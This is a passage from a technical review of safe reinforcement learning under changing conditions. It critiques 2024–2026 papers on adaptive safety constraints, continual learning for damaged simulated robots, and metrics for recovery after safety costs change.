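LILAC+ measures its adaptation speed by the largest recent change after which it returned to acceptable actions without an emergency manoeuvre. If the ratio is above 1, the traffic may change faster than the agent can follow, so LILAC+ tightens its limits.

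The most interesting part is how it turns a budget into a limit on single actions. If B is the part of the safety budget that remains and N the number of steps left, the next action may cost at most

(B / N) × 1 / (1 + aR + b max(0, ρ − 1)),

where R is the predicted risk and a and b set how strongly the layer reacts. With 10 units left for 100 steps, the basic limit is 0.1. If aR is 0.5, b is 1 and ρ is 1.5, the limit falls to 0.05.

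For ten driving trips with a total budget of 3 and no predicted risk, the rule starts with a limit of 0.3, which rules out a fast trip with a cost of 1. Each slow trip has zero cost and raises the limit, which reaches 3/3 = 1 after seven slow trips. The agent may then drive fast three times, and its total return is 5.8, the same as the average return from driving fast on a random 30% of trips. If *slow* starts to cost 0.2 after the fifth trip, the rule adjusts at once, without having to relearn a multiplier. The agent can then drive fast only on the last two trips, and its total cost is 2.6, still within budget.

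One weakness in the example is that the rule saves its whole allowance for consecutive fast trips at the end. That is fine for a yearly budget, but it is an unnatural way to drive. The rule also needs accurate predictions of each action's safety cost, so it doesn't solve the problem of stale estimates.

In the main experiment, with strong changes in traffic, Tomashevskiy averaged 30 runs from ten random seeds:

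| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints already removed about 97% of the violations. LILAC+ removed two thirds of the rest and lowered the reward by another 8%. Tomashevskiy calls this reward competitive, but it is 38% below the unconstrained agent's. Whether avoiding the last three violations is worth losing ten units of reward depends on how serious each violation is, but the paper counts every unsafe time step equally.

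The biggest limitation of these experiments is that LILAC+ gets the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator. The results therefore show how adaptive limits perform when the agent has accurate information about what has changed. A real car would have to infer the conditions, and Tomashevskiy acknowledges that a wrong estimate would produce the wrong limits.

### July 2026: comparing a change with past recoveries

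Tomashevskiy (2026) removes this shortcut in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*. A network learns to compress a window of recent transitions into a vector, the estimated context. It is trained to produce vectors that help predict the next state and are similar for all windows from the same traffic regime. A second network forecasts the vector ten updates ahead. The distance A between the current vector and the forecast measures the change the agent must cope with.

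The method, ASASC-NS, compares A with a capacity that it learns from experience. During training it records the changes after which the agent's violation rate stayed acceptably low over the next 1,000 steps. The capacity is a high quantile of these changes, so most of the changes that the agent has survived were smaller. The ratio ρ is now A divided by the capacity, and the limit on the predicted risk of an action is

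τ = τ₀ − k max(0, ρ − 1).

With a normal limit τ₀ of 0.3 and k = 0.1, a forecast change 50% beyond capacity lowers the limit to 0.25. If the proposed action exceeds the limit, a "shield" replaces it with the action of lowest predicted risk. The method can also subtract

b max(0, ρ − 1) × (predicted risk)

from the reward during learning. This penalty resembles a Lagrange multiplier that depends on the forecast instead of on past violations. It rises before any harm has happened and goes back to zero once the forecast is calm, so it needs no violations to climb and can't linger afterwards. But it also can't correct itself. If the forecast misses a change, the penalty stays at zero however many violations follow. ASASC-NS has no safety budget.

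Tomashevskiy tested four versions with ten seeds and 20,000 training steps each. The agent was a deep Q-network, which learns the value of each available action. The figures are the share of steps with a violation:

| Version | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps | Steps 3,000–5,000 after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.90% | 8.40% | 6.98% |
| Reward penalty only | 5.60% | 4.15% | 5.98% |
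| Shield only | 5.10% | 3.35% | 3.08% |
| Penalty and shield | 4.40% | 5.35% | 4.02% |

These figures can't all be right. The worst 1,000 steps of a run must be at least as bad as the average 1,000 steps after a switch, but in the penalty-only and shield-only rows they are better.

The experiment also does not isolate recovery. At every step the traffic regime changes with probability 0.5, so a regime lasts two steps on average, and the "first 1,000 steps after a switch" contain about 500 further switches. Unsurprisingly, the agent without a safety mechanism has almost the same violation rate early and late. Even in the calmest setting Tomashevskiy tried, a regime lasts only 100 steps on average. The results are better read as a test of driving in constantly changing traffic, where the shield seems to help. The paper reports no task returns, so the shield's effect on task performance is unknown,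 and a shield that made the car brake at every opportunity might score well on all three measures.

### September 2026: limits from forecast clearance

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) considers traffic regimes that change only between episodes, which is closer to the setting of the rest of the theory. Its method, FC-Goal, again infers a context vector, this time from the first transitions of an episode, and forecasts the vectors of at least ten future episodes.

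It adds a measured margin of error. It records how far its past forecasts were off and draws a region around each new forecast that would have contained a chosen share of the true values. Another network predicts a pessimistic value of the car's clearance, which is the distance to the nearest vehicle minus a safe distance that grows with speed. The agent samples possible manoeuvres and accepts only those whose predicted clearance stays above a margin for every context it checks in the region. If none qualifies, the car falls back on a cautious action such as braking in its lane.

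FC-Goal has no cumulative budget, and it does not compare how fast conditions change with how fast it adapts. Its limits tighten indirectly when traffic changes in unfamiliar ways, because its forecasts get worse, the region grows and fewer manoeuvres pass.

A theorem bounds the probability of insufficient clearance over the next n steps by α + nq. Here α is the chance that the true context lies outside the region (not the cost threshold), and q is the chance that clearance falls below its pessimistic prediction. With α = 1%, q = 0.1% and n = 10, the bound is 2% for every ten steps, which adds up to 100% after 500 steps. The theorem also assumes that both probabilities remain correct after a change, which is when a learned predictor is most likely to be wrong. The filter as described doesn't quite match the theorem, because it pairs the forecast for k *episodes* ahead with the car's position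 k *steps* ahead, although the context is constant within an episode.

Tomashevskiy trained a deep Q-network and a PPO agent with three seeds each. The next table averages over both, for traffic that changes after 30% of episodes:

| Version | Collision rate | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 17.52% | 10.47 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Constraint based on current context | 2.74% | 10.91 |
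| Forecast without margin of error | 2.03% | 10.51 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 |

Here the full method earned more reward than the unprotected agents, possibly because collisions themselves greatly reduce reward. When traffic changed after half of the episodes, the method cut the Q-network's collision rate from 19.12% to 0.95%, but reward also fell slightly, from 8.98 to 8.79. For PPO, it cut the collision rate from 16.56% to 0.20% and increased reward.

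Forecasting accounted for only a small part of the improvement. Knowing the current context cut the collision rate by four percentage points compared with a fixed constraint, and the forecast cut it by another 0.7. This small gain makes sense because traffic stays the same after 70% of episodes, so "no change" is already a good forecast, and the remaining changes are hard to predict. The margin of error then removed nine tenths of the remaining collisions. Three seeds are few for such comparisons, and the paper doesn't report how often the safety layer intervened.

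Tomashevskiy also tested the method on road layouts the agents had not trained on. Collision rates fell from 6.18% to 0.49% at an intersection and from 7.94% to 0.35% on a racetrack. The figures in the row for a straight motorway, 11.76% and 0.34%, exactly match the average of the detailed results for the merging task, but the row labelled merging has different numbers. At least one row therefore seems to be mislabelled, so the motorway result is best left aside.

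### Changing traffic, unchanging costs

None of the three 2026 papers compares its method with CPO, PPO with a multiplier, a PID controller or CASRL. The baselines are agents without constraints, agents with fixed constraints and reduced versions of the method. The experiments therefore support the claim that limits should depend on the traffic, but they can't show that forecasting context works better than a well-tuned multiplier. Independent groups would also need to repeat the experiments on other tasks.

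A more basic gap is that the experiments in all four papers on context vary how the world moves or how noisy the sensors are, but not what counts as an unsafe state. Heavier poles, restless patients and aggressive drivers make an unsafe state more likely. In a CMDP, these are mainly changes in the transitions. The formal descriptions in the May and July papers also allow the cost function to change, but neither paper reports an experiment that isolates such a change.

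Most of these methods would miss a change that affects only the safety costs. CASRL, ASASC-NS and FC-Goal infer the context from states, actions and next states, and leave out observed costs. Suppose a city lowers the speed at which it fines drivers, but traffic doesn't change. The transitions stay the same, so the estimated context does too, the forecast shows no change, and the limits aren't adjusted. A plain multiplier would react slowly, but it would start to rise after the first batch of fines.

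## 2025 to 2026: measuring recovery by return and violations together

Tests need to report both return and violations after a change in safety costs, because an agent can earn a high return while violating the constraints, or avoid violations by giving up on its task.

### When has an agent recovered?

Suppose that a task changes once and then stays fixed, and let OPT be the best return that a safe policy can earn in the new task. Four numbers describe the recovery:

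- the number of episodes until the return reaches OPT, minus a small tolerance, and stays there
- the number of episodes until the cost is at or below the threshold and stays there
- the return lost in the meantime, Σ max(0, OPT − Rₜ(πₜ))
- the positive violation in the meantime.

Recovery is complete only at the later of the two times. If either time is never reached, the agent has not recovered, and both sums run to the end of the test. This definition is not standard. Several published measures cover parts of it, but a search found none that requires both conditions after the task changes.

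In the driving task, once the cost of *slow* has risen from 0 to 0.2, the best safe policy drives fast on 12.5% of trips and earns 0.475 per episode, or 237.5 over the next 500 episodes. Three other agents compare as follows:

| Agent | Return | Return lost | Positive violation | Return recovers after | Cost recovers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adapts (30% fast) | 290 | 0 | 70 | 0 episodes | never |
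| Always drives slowly | 200 | 37.5 | 0 | never | 0 episodes |
| Adapts after 100 episodes | 248 | 0 | 14 | 0 episodes | 100 episodes |

The agent that never adapts has the highest return, and the one that always drives slowly has the lowest violation, but neither recovers. The agent that adapts recovers after 100 episodes. It gets a higher return than the best safe policy only because it was unsafe until then.

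The two totals together are still not enough to measure recovery. An agent that drives fast on 16% of all trips also earns 248 over the 500 episodes, with a positive violation of 14. It exceeds the threshold by 0.028 in every episode and will continue to do so, while the agent that adapted no longer exceeds it.

Recovery time is not a sufficient measure either. Suppose an agent drives slowly for 100 episodes and then switches to 12.5% fast. It also recovers after 100 episodes, but it loses 7.5 units of return and commits no violations. If a violation means a crash, this is the better recovery.

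Measuring recovery times takes some care because the best safe policy has an expected cost exactly at the threshold of 0.3. Its average cost over 100 trips will be above 0.3 about half the time, so a strict test would often fail a perfect agent. The test needs a tolerance for cost as well, and enough data to keep that tolerance small. Distinguishing an expected cost of 0.328 from one of 0.300 takes about 700 trips, which give the average a standard error of 0.01. In a simulator, the tester can freeze the policy at regular intervals and run that many extra trips.

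### Measures that cover part of recovery

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) surveys methods for changing tasks and defines adjustment time by performance. An agent has adjusted once its performance is within a set distance of the optimum. The agent must also satisfy its safety constraints during the adjustment, but the formula for adjustment time does not include this requirement. By the formula alone, the driver who never adapts has adjusted immediately, since 0.58 is above the new optimum of 0.475. The safety requirement is also too strict for an unannounced cost change, because the agent can discover the change only by incurring the new costs.

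*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) counts training as converged only when the return has stopped varying and the policy meets the constraints. It allows a soft margin when counting violations because it estimates costs from samples. However, this rule can accept a policy whose return has settled at the wrong level. For example, it would count the driver who always goes slowly as converged, because that driver has a steady return of 0.4 and a safe cost.

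Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) report the closest measures in *CSPO*: the share of training epochs with a violation, the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the agent is safe again, and how much of its return the agent keeps during that recovery. An epoch here is one round of data collection and policy updates. Their method, CSPO, adds a correction to the Lagrange multiplier whenever cost exceeds the limit. The correction grows with the excess and is larger where cost responds only weakly to changes in the network's weights.

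On simulated ant, humanoid and cheetah robots, CSPO took an average of 2.3 to 4.2 epochs to become safe again where cost responded weakly, and 5.3 to 7.5 epochs where it responded strongly. CSPO is designed to take more cautious steps in the second case to avoid overshooting. The tasks never change, though, so CSPO was recovering from violations caused by the learning process itself.

Two of these measures would need adjusting after a change in costs. A violation that never ends has no recovery time, so an average over completed recoveries would leave out the worst failures. An agent that adapts perfectly to the new driving costs keeps only 82% of its earlier return, because no safe policy can earn more, so return should be compared with the new optimum.

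*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) reports how often an agent reaches its goal safely in a test where the costs change. The paper warns that these rates are not comparable between cost settings, because the safe area differs. Each rate therefore needs to be judged against the best rate possible under the same costs. If the new costs block every path to the goal, the best possible rate is zero, and an agent that stays put has adapted perfectly even though it never reaches the goal.

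In his July paper, Tomashevskiy aligns violations by the time since traffic last changed. This is a useful way to look for a burst of violations, but the traffic changed too often to show recovery from a single change.

### Damaged robots and a coffee mug

The most direct evidence on neural-network agents comes from a group at Vanderbilt University. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) reports a pilot with three methods and two simulated robots. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) extends the pilot to eight methods and three benchmarks, with five random seeds for each method.

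Two of the benchmarks use running robots with a speed limit. The "half-cheetah" has a front and a back leg and a limit of 3.21 metres per second. The "ant" has four legs and a limit of 2.62 metres per second. Each time step above the limit has a cost of 1. After every million time steps, the experimenters remove or restore one leg of the cheetah, or both front or both back legs of the ant. Each run has eight phases, four of them with the intact robot.

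The third benchmark, Safe Continual World, uses a robot arm that must close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer. The task changes every 2 million steps, and the sequence runs twice. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, and the cost of each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it lies flat.

In the pilot, Coursey and colleagues found that one policy could handle every version of the task when the changes were milder, such as a different mass or friction, so they chose drastic damage. Because they also tell the agent when a task changes, the experiments test learning and memory but not the detection of changes.

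Both papers focus on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its ability to do an old task while it learns a new one. A standard remedy is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to weights that mattered in earlier tasks. During training, the agent minimises

loss on the current task + Σᵢ (k/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ is a weight of the network, θᵢ* is its value at the end of an earlier task, and k sets the strength of the penalty. The importance Fᵢ measures how strongly the weight affected the agent's choice of actions in that task. There is one such penalty for every earlier task.

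EWC by itself ignores safety. Coursey and colleagues tested two changes to it:

- Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward at every step.
- Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC) leaves the reward alone but divides each sample's contribution to Fᵢ by its cost plus 1. Weights that led to unsafe actions thus become easier to overwrite.

Safe EWC has a strong effect on the running robots. They earn one point for each metre per second, so under Safe EWC, exceeding the speed limit increases the reward for a step only if the robot runs more than 5 metres per second faster. CF-EWC has a much weaker effect because it only halves the importance of samples in which the robot was speeding. This reduces the protection of unsafe behaviour but gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

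### High returns with high costs

The comparison also includes plain PPO, CPO, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier, PPO with EWC, and PPO with experience replay, which mixes old data into each update. For the damaged cheetah, the averages over tasks and seeds are:

| Method | Final return | Normalised forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
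| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| PPO with multiplier | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| PPO with experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 |

PPO has the highest return, but its total cost is almost 19 times that of Safe EWC. On the intact cheetah, PPO ends with a return of 3,892. A cheetah that keeps to the speed limit can earn at most about 3,210 in a standard 1,000-step episode, plus whatever it could gain from the few violations that the experiment's cost limit allows. No safe policy can therefore match PPO's return, just as none can reach 0.58 in the driving task after the cost change.

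Experience replay has the opposite problem. Its safety cost is low mainly because the robot barely learned to run. The method also ran out of memory on the other two benchmarks.

For the damaged ant, the results are:

| Method | Final return | Normalised forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| CPO | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| PPO with multiplier | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
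| PPO with PID multiplier | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 |
| PPO with EWC | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| Safe EWC | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
| CF-EWC | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 |

Safe EWC does best here, earning about as much return as the three constrained methods at less than half their safety cost. Its cost advantage on the cheetah is less certain, because the standard deviation of its cost is 452, larger than the average of 393.

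The arm is much harder:

| Method | Success rate | Normalised forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO with multiplier | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

The PID method has the lowest safety cost but succeeds only 1% of the time; an arm can avoid knocking over the mug by never reaching for the faucet. Coursey and colleagues consider Safe EWC the best compromise, but a method that succeeds 14% of the time hardly solves the problem. CPO may be more useful where an occasional spill is tolerable, though its safety cost was high.

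Some of these failures may be due to how Coursey and colleagues set the limit. They gave the constrained methods a limit of 25, reasoning that a tilt of 25 degrees is acceptable. But their formal definition limits the total cost of an episode, not the tilt at each step. If their code does the same, a limit of 25 over 500 steps allows an average tilt of only 0.05 degrees, before discounting. Safe EWC doesn't use the limit, but its penalty is also severe. One step with the mug lying flat reduces its reward by 450 points.

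Coursey and colleagues conclude that methods designed for safety tend to forget, while methods designed for memory tend to be unsafe. The evidence supports the claim about memory methods well, but the claim about safety methods depends mostly on CPO. On the cheetah, the PID method forgets exactly as much as PPO with EWC, and Coursey and colleagues acknowledge that it retains its knowledge well there. On the ant, both methods forget very little.

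The pilot adds only limited support. On the intact cheetah, CPO lost 47% of its return between visits, compared with 20% for Safe EWC. But the pilot's CPO results for the ant match those in the later paper, so that paper seems to reuse the pilot's runs.

Another experiment compares putting the cost penalty in the reward with putting it in the training loss. With the penalty in the loss, the return is 2,036.6 and the cost is 6,422.6, exactly the same as for PPO with EWC. Coursey and colleagues suggest that the penalty was too weak, but a simpler explanation is that it had no effect. The measured cost is a constant with respect to the network's weights, so adding it to the loss doesn't change the gradient. The identical results could also be a copying error. Either way, the experiment doesn't show which placement is better.

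### Forgetting that leaves out safety

Coursey and colleagues define forgetting as the return at the end of one visit to a task minus the return at the start of the next visit. For the arm, they use success rate instead of return. Neither version includes safety cost, so a robot that moves just as fast but less safely when it returns to a task has a forgetting score of zero.

If the costs changed, a driver who failed to adapt could even score better on this measure than one who adapted. Suppose the cost of *slow* rises to 0.2 for a while and then returns to 0. A driver who adapted perfectly starts the final phase with a return of 0.475, compared with 0.58 at the end of the original phase, which gives a forgetting of 0.105, while a driver who ignored the change has a forgetting of zero.

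Coursey and colleagues divide forgetting by the amount the agent learned, which also distorts the score when the agent learned very little. The PID method learned almost nothing on the arm, so differences of about one percentage point in its success rate produce a score of −0.618. A negative score normally means that an agent improved between visits, and this is by far the best score in the table.

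Forgetting of safety could also be measured in this way, as the cost at the start of a visit to a task minus the cost at the end of the previous visit. Coursey and colleagues examine this question in their cost curves. All the methods compared there have more violations just after a task change, although the definition of safety stays the same. CPO's cost jumps when the arm switches from the faucet to the button and again when the button task returns later, while Safe EWC shows no such jump.

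### Cost over a whole task

Over the whole button task, however, Safe EWC's reported total cost is 42,172, five times CPO's 8,388. CPO also succeeds every time, compared with 39% for Safe EWC. CPO thus seems to recover from its visible burst of violations, while Safe EWC, which has no such burst, does worse in the long run. The size of the difference is uncertain because there are only five seeds and results vary widely between them. Still, the comparison shows why a test needs to measure both the initial burst and what follows.

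Total cost over one or two million steps combines the violations of early learning, the burst of violations after a change and any lasting excess. It also includes cost that the limit allows, so a slow robot scores better for staying far below the limit, even though the constraint only requires it to stay under.

A reader also cannot convert these totals into an excess over the limit. The pilot describes the total as a sum over all training steps. A million steps is 1,000 standard episodes, so an agent exactly at the limit of 25 per episode would accumulate 25,000 per visit. PPO's reported total for the intact cheetah is lower, at 20,007, even though its average speed at the end was above the speed limit. The totals are probably sums of averages from the training log rather than of the cost at every step.

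Averaging over tasks also hides that the intact cheetah accounts for about 90% of PPO's cost. Without its front leg, the robot averages less than 2 metres per second, so it rarely gets near the limit. Restoring the leg may therefore be more dangerous than removing it, because the robot has learned to push as hard as it can while the leg was missing.

### What a test of changing costs would need

The 2026 paper's formal definition allows both the costs and their limits to change between tasks. In the experiments, damage changes the transitions and a new arm task also changes the reward, but the speed limits and the cost of tilting the mug stay the same throughout. The experiments therefore show whether an agent can keep following an old safety rule in a new situation, but not whether it can learn a new rule.

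Lowering the cheetah's speed limit from 3.21 to 2.5 metres per second, without changing its body, would make a good test. A robot that had been running just under the old limit would violate the new one at almost every step, incurring a safety cost of up to 1,000 per episode. Its return would stay near 3,200, while the highest return possible within the limit would fall to about 2,500.

Such a test would need several things that the existing experiments lack:

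- A reference for the new optimum. The speed limit gives a ceiling, but a robot may not be able to reach it. The experimenters could train several agents separately on the new rule and use the best safe return they find.
- Changes in costs, rewards, transitions and thresholds, first one at a time and then together. Otherwise nobody can tell which change caused the violations.
- Changes in both directions. When a limit becomes looser, the old policy is already safe, and recovery depends on how soon the return rises.
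- A long stable phase after each change, with return and cost recorded for every episode. A million steps are about 1,000 cheetah episodes, which is probably enough to see a burst and its end.
- Runs with and without an announcement of the change. EWC needs to know when a task ends, but a city may lower a speed limit without telling the robot.
- A frozen copy of the old policy and a very cautious policy as baselines. Any useful method should beat the first on violations and the second on return.

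Reported results should include the share of runs that never recover, because an average recovery time over only the successful runs could make an unreliable method look fast.

EWC might do badly in this test because it pulls the network back towards weights that produced the old speed, and those weights are suited to the old safety rule. The requirement to remember every task can also be impossible to meet when the costs change. Formally, it requires a single policy that is safe in all tasks seen so far and earns nearly as much in each old task as before. In the driving task, a policy that is safe under both cost rules can drive fast on at most 12.5% of trips. Under the old rule it then earns 0.475 instead of 0.58, so it fails the requirement unless the tolerance is at least 0.105. An agent can avoid this only if it can tell which rule applies and choose its policy accordingly.

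### Why not use one weighted score?

Four numbers are harder to compare than one. Subtracting a multiple of the cost from the return, as Safe EWC does during training, would give each method a single score and make the methods easy to rank.

In the driving example, such a score fails for every possible weight. Over the 500 episodes, the total costs are 220 for the driver who never adapts, 164 for the one who adapts after 100 episodes and 100 for the one who always drives slowly. With a weight of 0.75 per unit of cost, all three score 125, and so does the best safe policy:

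| Weight on cost | Never adapts | Adapts after 100 episodes | Always slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 158 | 149.6 | 140 |
| 0.75 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 1 | 70 | 84 | 100 |

The driver who never adapts ranks first when the weight on cost is below 0.75, and the one who always drives slowly ranks first when it is above 0.75. The only agent that recovers does not rank first alone at any weight, because a linear penalty on cost does not give the best mixture a higher score than every other mixture. A best-responding agent swings between extremes for the same reason.

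A score that subtracts only the excess over the threshold works better. The agent that adapts comes first when the weight is between 0.75 and about 3.4. But at a weight of 10, the cap H/γ for the new task, it scores 108, and the driver who always goes slowly scores 200. At that weight, the agent that adapts would overtake the slow driver after about 1,730 episodes, so a tester could change the ranking by stopping earlier or later.

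The weight is also hard to choose. In the pilot, Coursey and colleagues set it to 5 by dividing the highest return of PPO with EWC by its highest cost. The later paper uses 5 for all three benchmarks, although one unit of cost is a step above the speed limit in two of them and one degree of tilt in the third. Coursey and colleagues warn in the pilot that a badly chosen weight could make an agent ignore safety or focus on it too much.

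A single score is useful in some cases. If a company pays a known fine for each unit over the limit, the fine is the right weight. An algorithm that chooses between several learners also needs one number for each, such as the joint score that the outer bandit of Wei and colleagues uses. But when nobody knows how heavily to weigh violations, a weighted score hides the trade-off between return and violations, which the operator most needs to see.

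Belouadah and colleagues use a simpler ranking with no weight, highlighting the best return only among the methods that meet the cost limit. Applied to the last 100 of the 500 driving episodes, this rule rejects the driver who never adapts and ranks the one who adapted above the one who always goes slowly. The rule can be harsh on methods just over the limit. In one of their navigation tasks, where the limit is 25, PPO with a multiplier has a return of 27.70 and a cost of 26.8, so it ranks below CSPO, which has a return of 27.11 and a cost of 24.0. The rule also ignores everything that happened before the final episodes. That may not matter for a simulated robot, but the operator of a real one would also want to know how many violations it took to get there.
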